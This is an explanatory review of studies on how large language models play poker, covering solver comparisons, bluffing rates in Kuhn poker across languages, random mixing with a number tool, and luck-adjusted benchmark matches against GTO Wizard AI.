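### Ten-nine on 8-6-5

In one hand with such a mistake, the player in the small blind has 10♦ 9♣ on a flop of 8♠ 6♥ 5♦. The small blind bets 4 big blinds and the player in the big blind raises to 11. The small blind must now fold, call or raise again, and will act first on the turn and the river.

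| | Call | Fold | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 12% | 88% | 0% |

The case for folding starts with the pot odds. Wang and colleagues don't give the size of the pot, but suppose it was 6 big blinds before the betting on the flop. The small blind must then pay 7 more to win 21, and so needs to win 7/28, or 25%, of the time. Only a seven completes the straight. Four of the 47 unseen cards are sevens, so the chance of hitting one is 8.5% on the turn and about 16% by the river. Both are well short of 25%, so a player who considers only these odds folds.

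This argument leaves out most of the hand's value. A seven would give the small blind the best possible hand, which could win a large pot because both players still have chips to bet. After a jack, two ranks would complete a straight instead of one. A ten or a nine would make a pair higher than any card on the board. The hand's equity against the big blind's range, which counts all the ways to win, is 32%, already more than the pot odds require.

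The count of sevens also can't explain how the solver treats other hands. J♣ 4♣ needs a seven for its straight too, but the solver folds it every time. That straight wouldn't be the best possible one, and the four adds little. The range also matters, because if the small blind folded every ten-nine here, the big blind would know that a seven could never have given the small blind the top straight.

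GPT-5.5's explanation correctly identified the straight draw and the two high cards, so the error was not a simple miscount. The explanation also cited the difficulty of winning the hand's share of the pot when acting first. This is a real disadvantage, recognized in standard poker advice, but GPT-5.5 gave it too much weight.

GPT-5.5 also assigned zero probability to a bluff that the solver makes with this hand more than a third of the time. Wang and colleagues class a bet or raise with less than 35% equity as a bluff.

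The L1 distance is the average of the differences for calling (0.51), folding (0.88) and raising (0.37), which is about 0.587. Wang and colleagues report 0.585, presumably from unrounded figures. The maximum possible distance is 0.667. A model that gave each action a probability of one third would have scored 0.222 on this hand.

The mistake loses little money, however, because the solver values the hand at only 3% of the pot and folding is worth nothing. It would be costly if GPT-5.5 made it with many hands. With the pot assumed here, the big blind's raise risks 11 to win 10, so it makes an immediate profit with any two cards if the small blind folds more than 11/21 (52%) of the time. A prediction for one hand doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 would fold that often.

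Even averaged over many hands, L1 doesn't show whether a model bluffs too much or too little, because it ignores the direction of an error. Two models could both score 0.2, one by bluffing too much and the other by bluffing too little. L1 also penalizes a player who bluffs at the right overall rate but doesn't mix actions with each hand. If the solver bets each of two equally common weak hands half the time, a player who always bets one and always checks the other has a distance of 0.333 on each hand.

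A model that can predict a solver's mix of actions may still not play that mix. It might correctly answer that the solver raises 37% of the time, then call every time in a game because calling is more likely. The prediction test measures the model's knowledge of the strategy, which may exceed its ability to apply it.

### Changing only the seat or the price

These tests can't show whether a model adapts to an opponent, because each question covers a single hand and the solver's answer assumes that the opponent also plays an equilibrium strategy. Even if a prompt revealed that the opponent folds too often, a model that correctly bluffed more would score lower for departing from the solver's answer.

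Frozen decisions are also well suited to testing whether a model reacts when one feature of the hand changes. Gupta's study did this for position, although only for opening hands and with models from 2023. No published study appears to have done it for bet size. A researcher could easily do so by giving a model Carl's A♣ 9♣ on the same board, with bets of 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 into the pot of 1,000, and checking whether it folds more as the equity needed to call rises from 17% to 40%. Giving the model Ruth's side of the hand, with many different weak hands at each bet size, would show whether larger bets include more bluffs.

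Wang and colleagues compared hands within the same public situation, changing the cards while keeping the price of calling fixed. Li and Huang (2026), in *ICM Out! Better Tournament Strategy from Computed Continuations, vs. Solvers and LLMs*, collected almost 118,000 all-in-or-fold decisions from each of two open models, across different hands, seats and stack sizes in a three-player tournament. They did this to create opponents for two computed strategies, but such decisions could also show how a model's choices change with its seat.

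Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, deliberately varied one feature, setting the big blind at 10, 50, 100 and 200 chips. At each level, six copies of the same model sat at a table with 1,000 chips each and played 3,000 hands. Five of the six models tended to enter fewer pots as the blinds rose. GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed.

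Rong and colleagues describe this as a response to the rising cost of playing a hand. But if both blinds rise together, the pot grows as fast as the price of entering it, so the pot odds stay the same. The stack depth, however, falls from 100 big blinds to five. The models that tightened up were reacting to the shallower stacks or to the larger numbers in the prompt. The cards also differed from session to session, so the experiment can't show how any of these models would play a particular hand at a different price.

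## Small games with exact solutions

Kuhn poker avoids most of these complications. It has one bet size and known equilibrium frequencies, so a researcher can have a model play thousands of hands and count how often it bets the jack.

### Bluffing in eight languages

*Skill Issue* (Cheng, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) did this with three small open models (Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3 4B and Ministral 3 3B) to find out whether a model is equally skilled in every language. Two copies of the same model played each other, each given the rules and the state of the game in one of eight languages. Native speakers checked the translations. The card letters and the commands for betting and checking were the same in every language, and the prompt told the model to reason in the language of the game.

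Each model played 28,800 games of three hands, and the player with more chips after the third hand won. That gives up to 7,200 jacks per model in each language, so luck can move the rates by only a percentage point or two. The table shows averages over the eight languages.

| | Bets the jack | Bets the queen | Bets the king | Folds the king to a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium with α = 0 | 17% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
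| Equilibrium with α = 1/3 | 33% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 1.7% | 55.1% | 95.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.5% | 71.7% | 88.0% | 3.2% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 44.4% | 56.7% | 71.8% | 16.1% |

The betting rates combine both seats, so the equilibrium figures must combine them too. When α is 0, the first player never opens with a bet, so only the second player's bets count toward the equilibrium rates. When α is 1/3, the value Murgoci and colleagues chose for their reference strategy, both players bet every king and a third of their jacks.

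Gemma bets nearly all its kings, so it should bet nearly a third of its jacks, but it almost never does. An opponent with the queen could therefore fold to every bet, because Gemma would almost always have the king. (The paper's text gives Gemma's highest bluffing rate, 2.4%, as a rate for the king, but its table lists that figure for the jack.)

All three models make their clearest mistake with the queen. If the first player bets a queen, an opponent with a jack folds and one with a king calls, so the bet wins one chip or loses two, an average loss of half a chip. Checking loses only a third of a chip on average against a sound opponent. The bet doesn't work as a value bet or a bluff, because only worse hands fold and only better hands call.

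In every language, each of the three models bet the jack least, the queen more and the king most. Cheng and colleagues count this ordering in Gemma's favour, and it does show that the model can tell a strong card from a weak one. But a sound player bets the jack more often than the queen, because the queen can win a showdown and the jack can't. A player who only bets more with better cards hasn't understood the purpose of bluffing. Qwen's 34.5% betting rate with the jack looks close to equilibrium, but Qwen also bets queens twice as often, so its bluffs may come from a general readiness to bet.

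Because each game lasts three hands, the equilibrium of a single hand is only a rough benchmark. A player who is level or behind in the last hand loses the game by checking a jack, so bluffing can't make the result worse. The published rates also don't include how often the models called with a queen. If Gemma's copies never folded a queen, Gemma was right not to bluff against them, though three hands gave it little evidence of this.

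### What the language changes

The share of jacks each model bet varied by language:

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.3% | 23.3% | 47.7% |
| Spanish | 0.9% | 22.5% | 48.2% |
| French | 1.3% | 26.2% | 36.8% |
| German | 1.9% | 33.7% | 52.6% |
| Malay | 0.8% | 33.1% | 46.0% |
| Chinese | 2.4% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Hebrew | 2.4% | 44.4% | 41.4% |
| Arabic | 2.3% | 47.4% | 42.0% |

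Qwen bluffs about twice as often in Arabic as in English or Spanish. The cards, the price and the mix of opponents are the same in all three languages, so a player working from the odds would have no reason to bluff more in one of them. So at least part of Qwen's bluffing depends on the language in which the game is presented.

Qwen may simply follow the game less well in some languages, so this doesn't mean it has learned a bolder style from Arabic poker writing. In Hebrew it bets with a king only 75.3% of the time, compared with 94.7% in English, and it folds a king to a bet 6.1% of the time, though a king can't lose. Ministral's betting in Hebrew barely depends on its card. It bets 41.4% of the time with the jack and 55.1% with the king. Across the six games Cheng and colleagues tested, the models generally did better in languages in which they also scored well on a standard knowledge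 test.

However, confusion is a poor explanation for Qwen's play in Chinese. The model bets the king 94.6% of the time and the queen 81.2%, almost exactly as in English, but it bets the jack nearly twice as often. The language seems to change little besides the bluffing. The reason is unclear because the prompt and the reasoning changed language together. Cheng and colleagues separated the two for Gemma, but its results in Kuhn poker hardly varied by language to begin with.

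These shifts had little effect on results. Kuhn poker had the smallest average gap of all six games between a model's best and worst languages. One likely reason is that a bluff near the break-even point earns about as much as a check, so even a large change in how often a player bluffs may barely affect the player's winnings.

All three models have only 3 to 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Cheng and colleagues caution that larger models may behave differently. Ministral folded kings 16% of the time, which suggests that it often fails at something simpler than strategy.

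Larger models can fail to use information they have computed. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on a bigger version of Kuhn poker with three players, 20 cards and up to three betting rounds. They trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to predict an opponent's hidden card from the language model's internal activity just before it chose an action. They also asked the language model to name the opponent's card. The probe was more accurate than the model's answer.

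The models often didn't act on this information. Across the poker game and two other kinds of game, Sobotka and colleagues estimate that playing optimally on the probe's predictions would have raised winnings in about 95% of games. Changing the models' internal activity to represent a different belief only weakly affected the final action, and putting the probe's prediction in the prompt did not reliably improve results. These results suggest that a bad call or a missed bluff can arise when a model turns an estimate of the opponent's hand into an action. They don't prove that the models "knew" the cards in any ordinary sense, because a probe can pick up information that a model never uses.

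### A hundred hands against older programs

The correct bluffing rates in Leduc Hold'em differ from those in Kuhn poker. *SAGE* (2026) describes a method that gives a language model equilibrium frequencies as a starting point. In its Leduc strategy, the first player opens with a bet 7.6% of the time with a jack and 73.5% with a king. The player therefore bets about one jack for every ten kings, compared with one for every three in Kuhn poker. A model that bet a third of its jacks in Leduc, as it might have learned to do from Kuhn poker, would bluff more than four times as often as this strategy does.

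Dai and colleagues measured how much eight language models won or lost at Leduc and at limit Hold'em. Their opponents were programs that had learned each game without language:

- NFSP (neural fictitious self-play) learns from games against itself, combining the best reply it can find with an average of its past play, which brings it close to an equilibrium.
- DQN (deep Q-network) estimates how much each action is worth and was originally built for video games in which nothing is hidden.
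- DMC (deep Monte Carlo) learns from the final results of many games against itself and was designed for the Chinese card game DouDizhu.
- CFR+ (a version of counterfactual regret minimization) goes through the game again and again, shifting towards actions it would have done better to take, and its average strategy approaches an equilibrium.
- DeepCFR does the same with a neural network in place of a table, because limit Hold'em was too large for the researchers to run CFR+.

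Programs trained to play poker learn to bluff without anyone teaching them to. In *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) bluffed more often than a deep Q-network (DQN). CFR tended to bluff with middling hands, while DQN bluffed more with its weakest ones. Their bluffs succeeded about equally often.

Each language model played 50 deals against each program, then the same 50 with the seats swapped. The results are net winnings over the 100 hands.

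| Model | Leduc: NFSP | Leduc: DQN | Leduc: DMC | Leduc: CFR+ | Limit: NFSP | Limit: DQN | Limit: DMC | Limit: DeepCFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −143.5 | −161 | −124 | −114 | −131.5 | −232.5 | −136 | −323.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −57.5 | −93 | −73 | −68.5 | −53.5 | −188 | −144 | −101 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +24.5 | −18 | −18 | −25 | +6 | −53.5 | −73.5 | −57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | −72 | −75 | −75 | −54 | −69 | −73.5 | −69 | −73.5 |
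| Llama3-8B | −77.5 | −108.5 | −90 | −71 | +8 | −177.5 | −58 | −206.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +41.5 | +60.5 | −22 | −24 | +43 | 0 | −24 | −205 |
| GPT-4o | +34 | +53 | −43 | −8 | −40.5 | −45.5 | −32 | −167 |
| o4-mini | +11 | +20 | −33.5 | −8 | −105 | +111 | −58 | −117 |

These figures come from the paper's table. Its text credits GPT-4o with GPT-4.1-mini's Leduc results.

Dai and colleagues call the unit chips, but it's probably the big blind, which is two chips. All the bets are whole numbers of chips, so a two-player hand can't produce half a chip. The results for Qwen3-8B also suggest that the unit is the big blind. Folding every hand loses 75 big blinds over 100 hands, less 1.5 for each time the opponent folds first, and all eight of Qwen3-8B's results equal −75 plus a multiple of 1.5. It almost certainly folded every hand, either by choice or because the software treated unusable answers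 as folds. If so, its results don't show how well it plays poker.

If the unit is the big blind, Qwen2.5-3B lost more in all eight matches than it would have by folding every hand, and so did the three OpenAI models against DeepCFR.

A hundred hands can't establish much more than that. Suppose a typical hand of limit Hold'em wins or loses about five big blinds. The effect of luck on the total grows with the square root of the number of hands, so over 100 hands it is typically about 50 big blinds, and 100 would not be very surprising. Leduc pots are smaller, but if a typical hand wins or loses two or three big blinds, luck can still easily account for 40 or 50. Replaying the deals with the seats swapped removes only some of this luck, because the players may bet differently the second time. Dai and colleagues give no margins of error.

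GPT-4.1-mini's result of 41.5 against NFSP is therefore only weak evidence that it was the better player, and its advantage over GPT-4o is not evidence of greater skill. Under the same assumption about limit Hold'em, and without another way to reduce the effect of luck, it would take about 40,000 hands to reduce the margin of error to five big blinds per 100 hands.

The results are more convincing together than individually, because luck alone would rarely make all eight models lose to both CFR+ and DeepCFR. But the losses to CFR+ were largely expected, since no player can beat an exact equilibrium strategy on average when the seats alternate. GPT-4o and o4-mini each lost only 8 to CFR+, which is hard to distinguish from breaking even.

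Dai and colleagues conclude that large enough models can exploit opponents that don't play an equilibrium. The wins over NFSP and DQN in Leduc are consistent with this, as is GPT-4's win over NFSP in an earlier system called Suspicion-Agent. But a player can also beat a flawed opponent by playing reasonably while the opponent makes mistakes, without noticing what they are.

The winnings also show little about bluffing. In a smaller match, Dai and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B play 100 hands of Kuhn poker against CFR+, and it lost 36 chips. A hand of Kuhn poker moves only one or two chips, so luck typically accounts for around 14 over 100 hands, and a loss of 36 probably reflects real mistakes. But bluffing with a jack breaks even against an equilibrium player, so Qwen2.5-7B could have bluffed with every jack or none without losing anything on average. The loss must have come from cruder errors,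 such as calling with a jack, folding a king or opening with a queen.

### Choosing at random

The second player in Kuhn poker should bet the jack at random one time in three. Language models pick each word partly by chance, which might make this easy for them. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested whether models can choose the right probabilities and whether they can act on them.

He used six models. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning have downloadable weights, and he ran them on his own computers. He accessed Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash through their makers' commercial services.

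Foster tested the choice of probabilities with a lopsided version of matching pennies. Row picks Top or Bottom and Column picks Left or Right, without seeing each other's choice. Row does better when the choices match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column does better when they don't. In the table, Row's prize comes first, and *k* is 2, 4 or 8.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | *k*, 1 | 1, 2 |
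| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

If Row plays Top with probability *p*, Column earns an average of *p* + 2(1 − *p*) from Left and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from Right. These are equal when *p* = ½. Column must likewise play Left with a probability *q* that makes Row indifferent, so *qk* + (1 − *q*) = *q* + 2(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 1/*k*.

Row should therefore play Top half the time, however large the prize for it becomes. As the prize grows, only Column should change strategy, by playing Left less often. The same principle applies to Ruth's bluffs on the river, where the right share of bluffs leaves Carl indifferent between calling and folding.

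The equilibrium depends on the opponent's prize, which people find hard to follow. When the economists Goeree and Holt ran the game with a large prize, 96% of the people playing Row chose Top. With reasoning switched on, Foster's six models also responded to their own prize, choosing Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time at *k* = 8.

A model playing the other role, Column, should choose Left 25% of the time at *k* = 4 and 12.5% at *k* = 8. Haiku came closest, at 19.4% and 16.7%. In both cases, Gemini never chose Left and Nemotron chose it nearly half the time.

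### Why an average of one half isn't mixing

At *k* = 2 the equilibrium is one half for both players, and every model's average as Row was within about a percentage point of that. The averages are misleading because the models almost always chose whichever action was listed first. Foster labelled the actions with neutral letters and wrote 12 versions of each prompt, with each action first in half of them. As Row, Gemma chose the first action in all 1,440 replies, Qwen in 1,432, Nemotron in 1,438, and each of the other three models in at least 348 of 360.

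A model that always picks the first option will choose Top in exactly half of these replies, but anyone who has seen the prompt can predict its choice. To find out whether a model mixes, an experimenter has to repeat each version of the prompt many times and look at the replies to each one separately.

The same caution applies to Qwen3 4B's 34.5% betting rate with the jack in Kuhn poker. That figure combines both seats, eight languages and every state of the score. Qwen could have reached it by always betting in some of those situations and always checking in others.

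Foster read 68 of the models' explanations in full. In all the sampled replies from Gemma and Qwen, and all of Haiku's as Column, the model worked out the equilibrium mix and then gave reasons for picking a single action. Models that chose Right often did so because it had the higher equilibrium probability. In one reply, Gemma wrote that the equilibrium was a coin flip, continued with "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top.

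### When the prompt gives the probabilities

In Foster's other test, the prompt named two letters and told the model to choose one with a stated probability, such as 1/3, and the other the rest of the time. There was no game, so the model had no opponent and no strategy to work out.

Without help, no model could reliably choose letters with the given probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal, the reasoning models nearly always gave the more likely letter. Gemma, Qwen, Haiku and Gemini did so every time, Luna in 954 of 960 replies and Nemotron in 3,794 of 3,840. A second player with a jack who followed the instruction to bet one time in three in this way would hardly ever bet.

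Qwen was less accurate when it reasoned before answering, with an average error across nine probabilities of 18.4 percentage points, compared with 9.1 when it answered immediately. This may be because a long argument ends in a conclusion that determines which letter to answer, while an immediate answer leaves some uncertainty.

Foster also raised the temperature on the models he ran himself. This setting gives less likely words a better chance of being chosen. The models' immediate answers became less predictable, but the extra variation moved the frequency of each choice towards one half, whatever the correct frequency was. As Column at *k* = 8, Gemma's rate of choosing Left rose from 28.1% to 31.7%, further from the correct 12.5%.

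When Foster had the models make ten decisions in a row with their earlier choices in view, one pattern replaced another. With equal probabilities, five of the six models mostly alternated between the letters, switching 80% to 99% of the time. When the named letter had a probability of 1/3, Gemma chose it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences, whereas random choice would produce that count in about 12. A player who bluffs a fixed number of times in every ten hands has the right average, but an opponent who can see the record can tell when the next bluff is due.

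### Giving the models a random number

Foster then offered the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. A model told to choose a letter with probability 1/3 can request a number and choose that letter if the number is below 1/3. The models could choose whether to use the tool and how to use the result.

In the task with stated probabilities, the models used the tool almost every time, and their errors fell close to the level that chance alone would cause. The game was harder, as the table shows. The last column gives the extra profit, as a share of the opponent's equilibrium winnings, that an opponent could make by studying half of a model's choices and playing against the other half. Each cell lists the figure without the tool first.

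| Model | Choices of a letter with stated probability 1/3 | Top as Row, *k* = 8 | Opponent's extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 33% | 50% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0%, then 40% | 95%, then 55% | 26%, then −2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3%, then 37% | 98%, then 58% | 24%, then 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0%, then 38% | 99%, then 78% | 16%, then 7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0%, then 31% | 99.7%, then 99% | 24%, then 11% |
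| Qwen3.8 27B | 0%, then 37% | 99%, then 74% | 22%, then 4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 4%, then 32% | 97%, then 53% | 56%, then 14% |

Haiku and Luna asked for a random number in nearly every game, and Foster found no reliable profit for their opponents. Gemma used the random-number tool in 98% of its decisions at *k* = 2, when neither of its actions looked better, but in only 7% at *k* = 4 and *k* = 8. Gemini also used it less as the prize grew. These two models would randomize to break a tie, but generally not when one action seemed better. Nemotron used the tool in 94% of its decisions at *k* = 4 and *k* = 8, but with the wrong probabilities. As Column at *k* = 8, it chose Left 31% of the time when it should have done so 12.5% of the time.

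### From coins back to cards

Foster's results are most relevant to Kuhn poker, where a player holding the only jack has no other private information to use as a source of randomness. They could explain why Gemma 4 E4B almost never bluffs, because a model that turns "one time in three" into its most likely action will always check. They can't fully explain how it plays, though, because it also bets more than half its queens, and the correct rate for queens is zero. Foster's Gemma model is also much larger.

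Leduc Hold'em has two jacks, so a player holding a jack could bet with one suit and check with the other. This method can produce a betting rate of 50%, but not 7.6%.

Texas Hold'em players can use their private cards to randomize their actions, so language models' failure to produce stated probabilities matters less there than one might conclude from Foster's figures.

Always taking the solver's most likely action could seriously hurt a model's play if it considers each hand separately. Suppose Ruth reaches the river with 40 weak hands in her range, and the solver bets each of them 30% of the time. Always betting 12 of the 40 and checking the rest would give the right number of bluffs. But if Ruth takes the solver's most likely action with each hand, she checks all 40 and never bluffs. The errors don't cancel out, because they all reduce bluffing. To avoid this, a model has to consider the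 whole range and choose which weak hands to bet.

The models' response to their own prizes is a greater concern, because private cards don't correct it. If Ruth bets 500 into a pot of 500, a third of her bets should be bluffs. If she bets 500 into 1,000, the share falls to a quarter, because Carl gets better odds on a call. But a successful bluff wins her twice as much in the larger pot. A player who focused mainly on their own prize, as Foster's models did, would be tempted to bluff more there, when they should bluff less. Matching pennies has no cards, bets or folding, so whether models make this mistake in poker remains to be tested.

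## Hold'em matches against a near-equilibrium program

No-limit Hold'em has the cards, folds and changing pot odds that matching pennies lacks. It also involves far more luck than Leduc, so a match of 100 hands would show almost nothing about a player's skill. For the GTO Wizard Benchmark, Provost and colleagues had each language model play 5,000 two-player hands and used a statistical method to remove most of the luck from the result.

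Both players start every hand with 200 big blinds. With stacks that deep, a player can bet the full pot on the flop, turn and river and still have chips left, so a bluff can be large and run over several rounds.

Their opponent, GTO Wizard AI, learned by playing hundreds of millions of hands against itself and computes its strategy while it plays. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the 2018 champion of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands. It doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it uses the same strategy against a model that never bluffs as against one that always does.

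GTO Wizard, the company behind the program, sells poker training, which *GTO Wizard Review 2026* (Pitt and Robinson, 2026) recommends to beginners and professionals. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that its program is hard to beat, and all four of the benchmark's authors work there.

### Taking out the luck

GPT-5.4 finished its 5,000 hands about 1,450 big blinds ahead, a win rate of 29 bb/100. Adjusted for luck, it lost 17.8 bb/100.

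*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) introduced the adjustment. Ruth's flush draw shows how it works. The pot is 1,000 with one card to come. Suppose nobody bets again. Ruth wins 1,000 if one of the nine remaining spades comes and nothing if one of the other 35 cards does. She wins about 205 on average, but either 1,000 or 0 in any single hand.

AIVAT needs an estimate of what each possible card is worth to her. It takes her actual winnings, adds the average of the estimates before the card, and subtracts the estimate for the card that came. If the estimates are exactly right, at 1,000 for a spade and 0 for anything else, the result is always 205:

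- Spade: 1,000 + 205 − 1,000 = 205
- No spade: 0 + 205 − 0 = 205

Poor estimates help too. Suppose the estimates are 600 for a spade and 100 for any other card, which average about 202:

- Spade: 1,000 + 202 − 600 = 602
- No spade: 0 + 202 − 100 = 102

These two results still average 205 when weighted by the chances of each card, but they are now 500 apart instead of 1,000. The average stays the same whatever the estimates are, because the amounts added and subtracted cancel out over all the cards that could have come. For the same reason, a player can't improve their expected score by changing their style to suit the method.

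Burch and colleagues extended this correction to cover a player's random choices as well as the cards. Their method is called AIVAT. If GTO Wizard AI calls a bluff two times in three, the benchmark can correct for the luck of whether it called in a particular hand. AIVAT also averages over the private cards that the program could have held after the same betting. It requires only one player's strategy, so the benchmark can use it without knowing the language model's strategy.

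GPT-5.4 won 29.1 bb/100 against GTO Wizard AI, but the win becomes a loss after three adjustments for luck. Averaging over the program's possible hands lowers the result to 5.5 bb/100. Subtracting 9.6 for lucky cards and 13.8 for the program's random choices that happened to suit GPT-5.4 leaves −17.8.

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so halving the spread, as the rough estimates did for Ruth, does as much good as playing four times as many hands. AIVAT typically cuts the spread to a third, which is equivalent to playing about ten times as many hands. In a match between professionals and the program DeepStack, Burch and colleagues used it to cut the spread by 85%, equivalent to 44 times as many hands. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) reports results for 15 sets of hands played by language models, where the median reduction was equivalent to playing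 54 times as many hands.

The better the estimates fit the actual play, the more luck they remove. Burch and colleagues tested this in Leduc Hold'em with estimates from an equilibrium strategy. The spread of results fell by 99.8% when both players followed that strategy, and by 75% when one of them called or raised at random.

Choosing AIVAT's estimates after seeing the hands can distort its results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation in the AIVAT Family of Techniques*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) did this with 10,000 hands from the Pluribus experiment and made every player appear to win more than 200 bb/100, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. They conclude that evaluators must fix the estimates in advance. Provost and colleagues don't explain how they chose theirs, but nothing suggests that they tuned them,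 and 13 of their 15 model configurations lost chips even before the AIVAT adjustment.

### What the models lost

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026), a paper mainly about giving models written poker rules, added default-prompt results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 against the same program. These matches took place in April and May 2026 and lasted at least 5,000 hands each. All the other results below come from Provost and colleagues. The standard error measures how far luck typically moves a result from the true average, which usually lies within two standard errors of the result.

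| Player and reasoning setting | Adjusted result, bb/100 | Standard error | Chips before adjustment, bb/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Extra High | −13.2 | 2.5 or 1.3 | not given |
| GPT-5.3, Extra High | −16.0 | 3.0 | −26.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | 2.8 or 1.4 | not given |
| GPT-5.4, Extra High | −17.8 | 3.7 | +29.1 |
| GPT-5.3, High | −18.2 | 3.9 | −22.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 | +20.9 |
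| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 | −12.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | 3.9 | −44.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 | −30.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 | 4.9 | −24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | 6.4 | −53.2 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 | −54.9 |
| Grok 4, High | −60.0 | 7.7 | −85.7 |
| GPT-4o | −60.9 | 7.6 | −58.7 |
| *Always folds* | −64.6 | 1.7 | −63.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | −107.9 | 9.1 | −159.1 |
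| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 | −173.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 | 15.3 | −190.2 |
| *Always checks or calls* | −241.0 | 13.4 | −269.3 |
| *Acts at random* | −284.9 | 15.1 | −301.7 |
| *Always goes all-in* | −380.6 | 2.2 | −332.4 |

The two papers use the ± sign in different ways. In the main results of Provost and colleagues, it means one standard error for the GPT-5 models and about two for all other models. The result for Claude Opus 4.6 (± 8.6) therefore looks more than twice as uncertain as the result for GPT-5.4 (± 3.7), although the standard errors are 4.4 and 3.7. The table above uses the consistent figures from their appendix. Li and colleagues describe their ± as one standard error in one place and as a 95% interval in another, so the standard error in each of their two rows has two possible values.

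With standard errors of 3 or 4, two models have to differ by about 10 bb/100 before luck is an unlikely explanation. The top seven rows are all closer together than that, so this test can't rank them. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.3 by only 1.8 bb/100, a gap that luck could easily produce. In *PokerSkill*, Li and colleagues call this result a paradox and suggest that deeper reasoning may give a model too many considerations to weigh.

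Larger differences between models are clear. GPT-4 lost more than twice as much as a player who folds every hand, while GPT-5.3 lost a quarter as much as that player. Provost and colleagues put the two models two years and nine months apart. Reasoning also matters, since GPT-5.4 lost 57.5 bb/100 without it and 17.8 at the highest setting. Raising GPT-5.3's reasoning setting from High to Extra High made no clear difference to its results but increased the cost of the match from $288 to $1,041.

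The best language models lost about as much to GTO Wizard AI as Slumbot did, although Slumbot's match was in 2022 and its result isn't adjusted for luck. Their results are also close to those of strong humans against other programs. The four specialists who played Libratus lost 14.7 bb/100, and the 33 professionals who played DeepStack lost 48.6 after adjustment for luck. Because the opponents were different, these figures don't show that GPT-5.5 plays as well as a specialist. A loss of 13 bb/100 is still heavy, since Kim and Sandholm say poker players regard a win rate of 10 as immense.

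No scores appear to be public for models released since June 2026. GTO Wizard claims on its undated *AI Poker Leaderboard* page that no model has won, but the page shows "Coming soon" instead of rankings.

### Re-raises without bluffs

Win rates don't show how a model plays, so Provost and colleagues also charted how GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.6 and GTO Wizard AI make two preflop decisions, the small blind's opening action and the big blind's reply to an opening raise. Each chart is a grid of the 169 types of starting hand, coloured by how often the player raises, calls or folds.

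GPT-5.3's clearest mistake was in how it played the big blind, where a player can fold, call or re-raise (a "three-bet"). It three-bet only its very best hands and called with almost everything else. GPT-4 made the same mistake against one of the models trained by Zhuang and colleagues, so the mistake has persisted even though results have improved enormously.

A sound three-betting range also needs weaker hands. Li and colleagues give an example in which the small blind raises to 2.75 big blinds and, according to a table written by poker experts, the big blind should re-raise to 9 with 5♣ 4♣. The big blind has already posted one big blind, so the re-raise risks 8 more to win the 3.75 in the pot. If the small blind folds more than 68% of the time, the re-raise makes an immediate profit. Even if the small blind folds less often, the big blind still has a hand that can make a straight or a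 flush.

GPT-5.3 would rarely make such a raise. Once an opponent noticed this and folded most hands, GPT-5.3 with a pair of aces would usually win only the 2.75 the opponent had already put in.

Provost and colleagues think the models mix their actions so little because they look for the best action with each hand and don't consider the whole range of hands that they or their opponent could hold. The charts fit this explanation, as does GPT-5.5's mistake with ten-nine in the study by Wang and colleagues. But the prompt may have encouraged this habit by telling the models to maximise their expected winnings. Against an opponent whose strategy is fixed, a player can do that by always taking the most profitable action with each hand, without mixing. A model that understood bluffing perfectly might therefore have ignored balance on purpose.

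Provost and colleagues also published no bluffing rates by bet size or seat, and no charts for the flop, turn or river. The match records could show whether a model bluffs more often when it bets more, because the matches included thousands of bets of different sizes.

### Misread cards

Some errors came from misreading the cards rather than from poor strategy. GPT-5.3, at its highest reasoning setting, confused suited and unsuited cards in about 2% of its hands. Most of these mistakes began before the flop and lasted for the rest of the hand. In one case it raised A♥ 6♠ from the small blind, giving the hand's "strong suited playability" as one reason.

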